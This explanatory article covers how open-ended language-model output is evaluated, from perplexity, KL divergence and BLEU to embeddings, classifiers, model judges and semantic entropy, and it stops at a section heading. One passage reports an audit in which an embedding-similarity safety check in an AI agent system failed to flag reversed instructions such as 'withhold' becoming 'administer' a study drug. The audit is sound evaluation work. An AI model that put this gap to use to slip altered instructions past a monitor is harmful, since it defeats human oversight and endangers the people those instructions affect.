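# Evaluating open-ended text generation by whole responses rather than tokens

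## What does scoring text token by token measure, and what does it miss?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the whole text it produces for one prompt is its response. Developers and researchers score responses to compare models or to find out what a new prompt has changed. Scoring is easy for arithmetic, because each question has a right answer. It is much harder for open-ended generation, such as stories, advice and conversation, where many different responses are acceptable and no reference answer exists.

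A token-level measure computes a score from the probabilities of tokens, or from matches between tokens or short sequences of them. A whole-response measure starts from one representation of the entire response, such as a label ("cautious") or an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists. Token-level measures came first and remain very common, partly because models generate text one token at a time.

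### How a response gets its probability

Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end marker.

Two settings change how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same response. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/θ, where θ is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 0.94.

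The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule of probability. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write it with the end marker included. For a prompt x and a response y of N tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{n-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Try" as the first token, 0.4 to "again" after "Try", and 0.9 to the end marker after "Try again". The response "Try again" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Without the end marker, the product would be 0.2, which is the probability that a response begins with "Try again", including longer responses such as "Try again tomorrow".

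Repeating the multiplication for every possible response gives the output distribution, which is the probability that the model gives each possible response to the prompt. The token probabilities fully determine this distribution, so they contain all the information about what the model tends to write, including what its responses mean. That information is hard to extract.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the most common score built from token probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

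$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{n-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, 4. On average, predicting each token is as uncertain as predicting the roll of a fair four-sided die.

People use the number in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to measure how well a model predicts human-written text, where lower is better. The other is to have a fixed model score text that another model wrote, where a lower score means the text is more predictable. In both cases the number depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing models with different vocabularies requires a common unit. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual remedy, bits per byte, which is the total negative log-probability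 (in base 2) divided by the number of bytes in the text. The total for the three tokens above is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, so if they spell out 12 bytes, the score is 0.5 bits per byte.

Predictable text is not always good. In a small set of continuations in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. The one with the highest perplexity was a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an odd place. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) treats perplexity as a weak proxy for fluency because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning, and one can even construct nonsense with the same perplexity as human prose.

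Averaging over tokens can also hide the one mistake that matters, such as a missing "not" in medical advice. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a wide class of models, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones, where correctness is beyond dispute. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string correctly and with near-certainty, then at sufficient lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly, with log-perplexity close to zero. In the paper's experiments, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings grew, the model's predictions for the two became almost identical, so it was very unlikely to output the final 1, but this error barely affected the average. For example, if 999 tokens have probability 0.999 and one has probability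 0.001, perplexity is about 1.008.

Perplexity also combines accuracy and confidence in one number. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, always with the same confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 90% of the time and assigns each prediction a probability of 0.999 has a perplexity of about 2.0. A model that is right only 80% of the time and assigns each prediction 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65, so choosing the model with the lower perplexity would mean choosing the less accurate one.

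### KL divergence

Perplexity scores one text at a time. To compare two models p and q over all their possible responses, the standard quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two output distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Thanks to the chain rule it also breaks up into a sum over tokens:

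$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\text{prefixes } s} p(s)\;\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here a prefix s is any beginning of a response, p(s) is the probability that p's response starts with s, and the last factor compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. The formula adds up how far apart the models' next-token probabilities are at every point a response could reach, weighted by how often p reaches that point.

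The KL divergence between two models' token distributions depends on the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings. Suppose model p answers a question "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "Yeah" with probability 0.1, and model q has these probabilities reversed. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If "No" replaces "Yeah" in both models, the divergence is still 1.76, even though the models now favor opposite answers instead of different wordings of the same answer.

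Merging "Yes" and "Yeah" before comparing reduces the first divergence to zero. Merging strings this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. A tiny KL divergence between two models is therefore good evidence that their responses differ little in meaning, but a large one is only weak evidence that the meanings differ.

### Overlap with a reference

The other family of token-level measures ignores probabilities and counts shared words. BLEU, which came out of IBM's work on machine translation, checks how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) also occur in a human-written reference. With h(k, ·) for the number of times n-gram k occurs in a text, c for the candidate and r for the reference:

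$$P_n = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(h(k,c),\,h(k,r)\big)}{\sum_k h(k,c)}, \qquad \text{BLEU-}N = b\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln P_n\right)$$

The factor b penalises candidates shorter than the reference, and N is usually 4. ROUGE, which comes from work on summarisation, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. One variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the fractions of the two texts that it covers.

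If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is "the cat lay on the mat", five of the six words match and so do three of the five word pairs, so BLEU-2 is √(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71. ROUGE-L is 5/6, or 0.83. Standard BLEU-4 is zero because no run of four words matches. The candidate "the cat never sat on the mat" contradicts the reference, but its BLEU-2 is 0.76, higher than that of the near-paraphrase.

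This crudeness is tolerable for translation because the source sentence determines what a good output has to convey, so good translations tend to resemble one another. *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) makes the same point about summaries. A conversation puts far fewer limits on what a good reply can say. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The human reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts happily and mentions a film about Turing. The model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0 even though it is perfectly good.

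The scores agreed poorly with human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlation was 0.36 for BLEU-2, the highest of any measure, and 0.12 for ROUGE. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. By contrast, ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95.

Stories gave much the same result. Guan and Huang found that BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.03 on five-sentence stories and 0.12 on longer ones. In their reference story for the prompt "Jack was at the bar", Jack finds a lost phone. A sensible story in which Jack drinks too much and wakes up with less money scored 0.14, while a muddled one in which he starts drinking after the bartender has announced closing time scored 0.20. In *Perception Score*, Gu, Wu and Yu (2021) paid people to write better story endings than the originals,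 and also to spoil the originals with the smallest possible edit ("happy about his nice day" became "upset about his day"). The better endings averaged 0.16 on BLEU-1 and the spoiled ones 0.68.

Part of the problem is having a single reference, since a good reply can differ from it in meaning as well as in wording. Liu and colleagues also tried measures that use word embeddings to compare the reply's meaning with the reference's, and these did no better than token matching (correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter, none significant on Ubuntu).

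Perplexity can score a text without a reference, but early results were mixed. Guan and Huang negated it so that higher meant better, and got a correlation of 0.25 on the short stories and −0.07 on the long ones, where repetitive text scored well. Gu and colleagues graded whole systems by how well each predicted the human-written text. Used this way, perplexity beat every version of BLEU on three of five tasks.

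The systems in those experiments are primitive by current standards, but token-level scores also match human ratings poorly on text from newer ones. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models. Perplexity's strongest correlation with any of the eleven rated qualities was −0.23. They also had a language model grade the stories, and this whole-response measure did badly too. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, while human readers rated the two groups about equally (3.27 for the machines, 3.16 for the people).

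### The probability of a string and the probability of a meaning

Suppose someone asks a model whether to lend a brother some money, and the model has only five possible responses.

| Response | Probability | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No, don't. | 0.30 | refuse |
| Yes, if you can afford to lose it. | 0.20 | lend if affordable |
| Sure, as long as you can spare it. | 0.18 | lend if affordable |
| Go ahead, provided you could manage without it. | 0.17 | lend if affordable |
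| Lend it, but only if losing it wouldn't hurt. | 0.15 | lend if affordable |

The model advises lending 70% of the time, but its most likely single string is "No, don't." This is because the refusal has only one phrasing in this example, while the advice to lend splits its 0.70 probability among four. Greedy decoding returns the refusal on every run, because "No" is the most likely first token. An evaluator who looked only at that output would wrongly conclude that the model usually advises against lending.

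Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* after finding it in multiple-choice tests. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the correct option was written as "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability. Only the wording had changed, and most of the probability for the right answer was on strings like "United States", which weren't among the options. Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is", so that an option isn't ranked lower merely because its phrasing is rare. This raised accuracy on most of their datasets, but it requires a list of options, which open-ended generation doesn't have.

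*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which the split is harmless. The total probability of strings outside the list must be smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options. If the options above were "No, don't." and "Yes, if you can afford to lose it.", the gap would be 0.10 and the probability outside the list would be 0.50, so the condition would fail.

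In general the probability of a meaning m is a sum over all the strings that express it:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\varphi(y)=m} p(y \mid x)$$

The function φ maps each string to its meaning. Adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning gives what *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls "semantic probability". This sum has two problems.

One difficulty is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L strings of length L. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50 combinations. A paragraph of advice is far longer. Reusing partial calculations doesn't help much either. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) point out that even computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires a sum over roughly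 V^L sequences, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. For a property like politeness, which a neural network has to judge from the full text, there is also no known way to reuse the judgment of the first half when judging the whole.

The other difficulty is that someone has to supply φ, the sorting of strings into meanings, because token probabilities don't include one, and the sorting can be disputed. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs when the possible events are heads and tails. The table above has a milder version of this problem. "If you can afford to lose it" and "as long as you can spare it" are close in meaning, but a strict reader might separate them.

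None of the token-level scores computes this sum. Perplexity scores one string at a time. KL divergence covers all strings but treats each one separately, as the "Yes" and "Yeah" case showed. BLEU and ROUGE don't use the output distribution.

Sampling avoids the size problem but gives only an estimate. An evaluator can draw 100 responses, sort them by the advice they give, and count each group. If the true share for one piece of advice is 70%, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, however many strings the vocabulary allows. Rare meanings require many more samples. Advice that the model gives once in 10,000 responses will probably not appear even in 1,000 draws.

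### Where token-level measures are strong

Token-level measures have advantages, most obviously that they take little work to compute. A model can compute the perplexity of an existing text by processing it once, without generating anything, and BLEU requires only counting. No human or second model has to read the text, and the same inputs give the same score.

Token probabilities, where available, are also exact. From one sampled response, an evaluator who counts meanings learns only which meaning came up, but the same response comes with the full next-token distribution at every position. Amini and colleagues use these distributions to estimate the KL divergence between two neural models, p and q, which nobody can compute exactly because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. The simple estimate draws responses from p and averages ln(p/q). It is right on average but noisy, and it can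 be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Their version replaces the log-ratio for each drawn token with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. They tested it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after training it towards positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, both methods put the divergence at 6.76, but theirs cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with hardly any extra computation.

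Low noise matters most to model builders who must choose between training datasets based on small trial runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared how far a benchmark spreads models apart (signal) with how much one model's score varies between the last checkpoints of its training (noise). Switching from accuracy to a score based on token likelihood raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On 90% of the benchmarks, the switch also made small models a better guide to how large ones would rank. However, those tasks have correct solutions whose likelihood one can measure, unlike requests for advice.

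Scoring text token by token requires access to the model's probabilities. Wagner and Abend note that these aren't available for closed models, so an outside evaluator has to approximate them by sampling responses. This removes much of the cost advantage, because the evaluator is already paying for the responses that a whole-response measure would need.

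## How is a whole response turned into something that can be compared?

To compare responses by meaning, an evaluator replaces each one with something simpler and compares the replacements. The usual choices are an embedding, a cluster of embeddings, a label from a trained classifier, or a score from a language model acting as judge. For the five answers about lending money to a brother, a classifier could label each one "lend" or "refuse", and a judge could grade each for caution from 1 to 5. An embedding would record some mixture of subject, advice and wording that nobody specified in advance.

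### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, which is a single list of numbers. It computes a list for each token in its context, then either averages these lists or keeps only the last token's. The small encoder that Adeola (2026) tested in *Focus On Facts* outputs 320 numbers and ignores everything after the first 1,024 tokens. A one-line reply and a 500-word essay both become 320 numbers, so the essay loses most of its detail. Embedding a response takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the encoder, and it requires no human labels.

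The standard way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Suppose an encoder that outputs only three numbers gives "Yes, if you can afford to lose it" the embedding (1, 2, 2) and "Sure, as long as you can spare it" the embedding (2, 1, 2). The products of the matching numbers add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each list has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. If "No, don't" gets (2, −2, 1), its cosine with the first answer is (2 − 4 + 2)/9 = 0.

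The highest possible cosine is 1, but what counts as high depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of Reddit comments. It was 0.92 with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare texts, but 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet, two encoders trained for that purpose. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be unusually high with mpnet but unusually low with DeBERTa-v3.

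To describe a set of responses, an evaluator can average the cosines of all pairs. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, use a variant that gives 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are all at right angles. They put the cosines of N responses in an N × N table, divide it by N, take the eigenvalues λ of the result, and compute

$$I=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

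For two responses with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. The two answers in favor of lending therefore score about 0.31, while pairing the first of them with the refusal gives a score of 1. On three sets of responses of about 500 words, mostly biographies and other encyclopedic text, this score predicted factual errors better than the rival uncertainty measures. The idea is that facts the model has learned tend to recur across samples, while invented details vary.

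### Training decides what counts as similar

Developers train encoders on examples of texts that belong together. In the setup that *PromptEmbedder* (2026) describes, each example has a query, a relevant document, and a "hard negative", which is a document that looks relevant but isn't. The relevant documents for other queries in the same batch serve as further negatives. If s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the right document, and each s⁻ is its cosine with a wrong one, the training loss is

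$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(s^{-}_j/\tau)}$$

The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in score. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the right document scores 0.8. If a single wrong document scores 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If the wrong document scores 0.9 instead, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the network to pull the right document closer and push the wrong one away. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses this kind of loss in three stages: broad pretraining, then retrieval with hard negatives, then a mixture of retrieval, classification, clustering and similarity tasks.

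Only the choice of examples ties this formula to meaning. If the wrong documents in a batch are about other subjects, an encoder can achieve a low loss by recognizing the subject alone. Training will do little to make it sensitive to the word "not" unless the data contain texts that differ mainly in that word. The usual human ratings don't correct for this. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the standard rating scale for sentence similarity is mostly about topic. It runs from 0 for different topics, through 0.2 for the same topic, to 1 for complete equivalence, and does not specifically address negation.

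Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show what this does to a cosine. Imagine that an embedding splits neatly into a part c that holds what the evaluator cares about and a part z that holds everything else, such as topic and style. Then

$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\|c_1\|^2+\|z_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_2\|^2+\|z_2\|^2}}$$

Suppose two responses give opposite advice on the same topic. The c parts of their embeddings have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and the z parts are identical with length 3. The cosine is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, even though the responses completely disagree. Real embeddings don't separate cleanly into c and z, which makes the problem harder to correct.

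### Negation and changed facts

Cao tested this with news headlines and similar sentences. One headline reported that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. People rated another headline about the same study as nearly equivalent to it (0.96 out of 1). One version of the BGE encoder gave the two headlines a cosine similarity of 0.88, but gave the first headline and its negation 0.96. Across eight encoders, the true paraphrase scored higher than the negated sentence in 77% of such cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

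Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in its output that best separate paraphrases from negations. This raised the success rate to 82% and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. On a harder test that combines negations with antonyms, where guessing scores 33%, weights learned from 200 examples raised the average from 59% to 74%.

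The problem is worse when a faithful paraphrase uses entirely new words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in a working AI agent system. The check was supposed to flag a rewritten instruction whose meaning had changed, and it did so only if the cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine at 0.96. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the audit, including some that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity.

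Frias attributes this to people reversing an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it by changing nearly all of them. In the test texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful restatements shared about 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher cosine similarity to the original 79% to 90% of the time. So their embeddings contain information about the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. Each condition had only ten pairs.

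Switching to one of these better encoders did not repair the check, and neither did a formula that took word overlap into account. The formula reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) on the texts used for the repair study, but only 53% on texts from a separate writing session, barely better than chance.

Adeola ran a larger test on single wrong facts. For each of 8,327 passages, a language model wrote a near-copy with one error (for instance, changing the game Bubble Witch to Candy Crush) and a faithful but wordier rewrite. The encoder gave the near-copy the higher cosine in 99.6% of cases. This test was much harsher than Cao's because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and longer rewrites scored worse. But even among the least expanded quarter of the rewrites, the near-copies scored higher on average.

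Retraining the encoder on 66,610 such triplets raised its success rate from 0.4% to 29% but made it worse at other tasks. When a classifier used its embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of an article and its summary also became less correlated with human ratings of relevance (0.12, down from 0.41), probably because the retraining penalized any missing fact and a summary has to leave facts out.

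### Length, tone and format

Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine at each length. Between 10 and 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

These shifts are large enough to create false findings. An earlier study by Liu, based on DeBERTa, had concluded that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month. The replacements matched the originals only in length, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference fell from 4.0 standard deviations to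 1.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

Another popular correction subtracts the average embedding from each embedding and rescales the results to the same length, but this can do harm. Liu and Shu applied it to 293 short stories from an experiment in which writers who had seen an AI's idea produced more similar stories than those who hadn't. This effect appeared with all three encoders before the correction and reversed with all three afterwards.

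Length doesn't always have such an effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 paraphrased paragraphs and found no component of the embedding that tracked length strongly enough to shift the cosine much. The results may differ because a paraphrase keeps the content, while cutting a comment short removes some of it. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) likewise reports that changes of subject within a text are a better predictor than length alone of when the embeddings of long texts will crowd together. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a published result on length holds for their own encoder and texts, but they can easily check with Liu and Shu's random replacement, which reuses embeddings they already have.

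Embeddings of whole responses capture little about layout. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, separately for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and 0.14 with the form ratings, and the second correlation was not significant. Whether both responses used lists was strongly related to the form ratings (0.59) but almost unrelated to embedding similarity (0.14).

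The token-level measures did better on meaning (BLEU 0.54, ROUGE-L 0.53), perhaps because here they compared two responses directly instead of matching each against a single human reference. The best result, 0.61, came from applying the same encoder to one sentence at a time and matching each sentence with its counterparts in the other response. With only 90 pairs, the exact ranking is uncertain.

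The choice between these measures can reverse a conclusion. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Different models' responses moved 10% closer together when measured by whole-response embeddings, but 10% further apart when measured by sentence matching.

Tone and style affect embeddings to some extent. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared literary texts with language models' imitations and found a moderate-to-weak sensitivity to the author's style. An evaluator who wants to study style can use an encoder built for it, such as StyleDistance, which *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) ran alongside an ordinary encoder on the same summaries. To rule style out, an evaluator can simply count surface features, as *Creative Priming* (2026) did. The training methods it compared produced responses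 averaging from 23 to 410 tokens, so differences between their embeddings could have come from style as well as content.

Many recent encoders also accept an instruction, which an evaluator can use to ask for a particular kind of similarity, such as whether two responses give similar advice. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (*Your Prompt Should Do More*, 2026) tried about 50 instructions on eight encoders and found that they often had only weak effects. On a set of science questions, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions for one of the strongest encoders.

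In another experiment, the researchers told an encoder to find the passage that answers a question. It ranked the right passage first 72% of the time. When they added a paraphrase of each question to the pool, its accuracy fell to 1%, because it usually ranked the paraphrase first. Retraining with such paraphrases as wrong answers raised accuracy to 47% and hardly affected normal performance. Two of the eight encoders followed instructions well on a translation task, so the approach can work. But these were all search tasks, and an evaluator would have to test the approach on responses.

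### Clusters

A clustering algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together. The widely used k-means algorithm starts with k center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each response is then represented by its group number, and the evaluator can count how many of each model's responses fall in each group. This takes very little computation once the embeddings exist. However, it discards all differences within a group, and someone has to choose k and read some responses to find out what those in each group have in common.

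Clusters are best at showing broad differences in subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) mapped the embeddings of text that several models wrote with minimal prompting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models concentrated on science and technology and DeepSeek's on religion, while Qwen's often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. A different encoder produced much the same pattern.

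However, clustering misses differences in meaning that the encoder doesn't capture. If "withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" have nearly the same embedding, they will probably land in the same cluster. A stricter method puts two responses in the same meaning class only if each implies the other.

### Labels from a trained classifier

Someone who knows which difference matters can train a classifier to detect it. People label a few thousand responses, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels, often from embeddings. The simplest kind, logistic regression, gives each number in the embedding z a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

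$$p(\text{label}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(w\cdot z+b)\big)}$$

A classifier can detect a difference that topic would obscure in a plain cosine comparison, because its weights w can favor the numbers in the embedding that carry the relevant property. The labels discard all other differences, so two responses labelled "lend" count as identical even if one recommends a written contract and the other says to ask for nothing back. Labelling takes the most work, and after that each new response requires little computation beyond its embedding.

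A classifier may still learn a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained one to detect gratitude in short comments. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen comment that isn't, was between 0.94 and 0.97 across eight variants of the method. But a model that used only word statistics, length and punctuation also scored 0.97, and adding the classifier's embedding-based score raised that only to 0.98. One comment the classifier got wrong was a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult.

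Such classifiers also depend on the exact encoder. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained logistic regression to recognize toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They left the classifier unchanged and added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence can stay high because noise can flip the sign of w·z + b without bringing it close to zero, and the classifier is uncertain only near zero.

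The noise was larger than it may sound. AUROC had collapsed by a noise level of 0.028, but by the paper's formula for random noise, this level applies to each of 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about 0.84, compared with 1 for the embedding. The paper cautions that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much a typical update would hurt the classifier, but it does show that a classifier's confidence is a poor warning sign. Replacing the encoder with an unrelated one would make the old weights meaningless, since the tenth number in one encoder's embedding has no set relation to the tenth in the other's. The safe course is to retrain the classifier after every change of encoder and test it again on labelled examples.

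### Scores from a model judge

A language model can also read each response and grade it according to written instructions. Changing the criteria takes a new sentence in the instructions rather than thousands of new labels, and the judge can account for a "not" or a condition that an embedding would capture poorly. However, the score reflects only the criteria in the instructions, and judges have their own biases. The judge that gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity could not distinguish between those stories.

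Judging takes more computation than embedding, especially for long texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the facts in their responses by having a model split each one into separate claims and compare them with a reference article. About 65,450 responses with 25 to 60 claims each came to at least 1.6 million claims. The researchers suggest using embeddings as a low-computation first pass to complement such checks. In *ARGENT*, Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues (2025) built a model specifically to evaluate open-ended text without a source or reference, and they report that it agrees more closely with human judgement than existing metrics do.

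### Choosing a representation

The representation determines which differences between responses can be measured, so evaluators should choose it based on the difference they care about. To test whether a new prompt makes a model more likely to recommend lending, an evaluator needs a label or a judge's score for that advice. If nobody knows what might change, embeddings are a better starting point because they aren't tied to a single property, though someone then has to read the responses to learn what changed. The choice of representation also affects how likely a statistical test is to detect a change.

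Li and colleagues propose a procedure for checking a measure before relying on it. The evaluator first writes down what the measure should capture and what it should ignore, such as topic and length. The evaluator then collects clear examples of high scores, low scores and borderline cases, and has experts check whether the measure ranks them sensibly. Finally, the evaluator tests how well the unwanted features alone predict the score, and whether the score predicts human ratings better than those features do. Such checks are rare. Of 17 influential papers Li and colleagues reviewed, only one had firmly established agreement with an independent measure, and none had fully ruled out that its score reflected something like topic or style.

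The human check can be small. Qiu and colleagues used eight raters and 270 ratings per round, which was enough to show that their embeddings missed most of what people noticed about form. The texts should resemble those in the real comparison but come from someone other than the person who tuned the measure, since Frias's repair looked good until it was tested on another writer's texts.

Once the measure passes, every part of it has to stay fixed, including the encoder's version, the treatment of length, any cutoff, and the judge's instructions. This can be difficult with commercial services. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, used an OpenAI encoder through an online service and reports that it did not pin a dated version, so a later rerun might not use the same model.

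Choosing the measure in advance also prevents evaluators from trying several and keeping the one with the most attractive result. Liu and Shu chose their corrected measures only after they saw the problem with length, so they present their new findings about Reddit as descriptions of the particular comments they studied.

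## Is a model's uncertainty better measured over meanings than over tokens?

When a model is asked the same question ten times, widely varying answers suggest that it lacks the relevant fact, so developers use this variation to predict which answers are wrong. Most of the evidence therefore comes from factual questions with short answers rather than from open-ended writing. Such questions make it easy to compare measures, because a good uncertainty score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

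Entropy is the usual measure of scatter. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. Its value depends heavily on whether the outcomes are strings or meanings.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed taking the entropy over meanings and called the result semantic entropy. The evaluator samples several answers and sorts them into meaning classes, putting two answers in the same class if each entails the other (if either one is true, so is the other). Each class c has a probability P(c | x), the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and the entropy then runs over classes:

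$$ \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

A second model judges entailment. It has to take the question into account, since "1989" on its own implies nothing about Berlin.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Berlin Wall fell.

| Meaning class | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | "1989." "In 1989." "It was 1989." "It fell in 1989." "The year was 1989." "That happened in 1989." "The wall fell in 1989." "The wall came down in 1989." "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." | 0.9 |
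| 1991 | "It fell in 1991." | 0.1 |

All ten strings differ, so the entropy over strings is ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. The entropy over meanings is only −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. If another model answers "1989." five times and "1991." five times, both entropies are ln 2, or 0.69. Entropy over strings therefore rates the first model as much less certain than the second, even though nine of its ten answers mean the same thing, while entropy over meanings rates the second model as less certain.

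This example uses the "discrete" version of semantic entropy, which counts answers and needs only their text. The standard version weights each sampled answer by its probability, then rescales the class probabilities to sum to one. It usually averages the log-probability over tokens first, so that long answers don't count for less.

### The first large comparison

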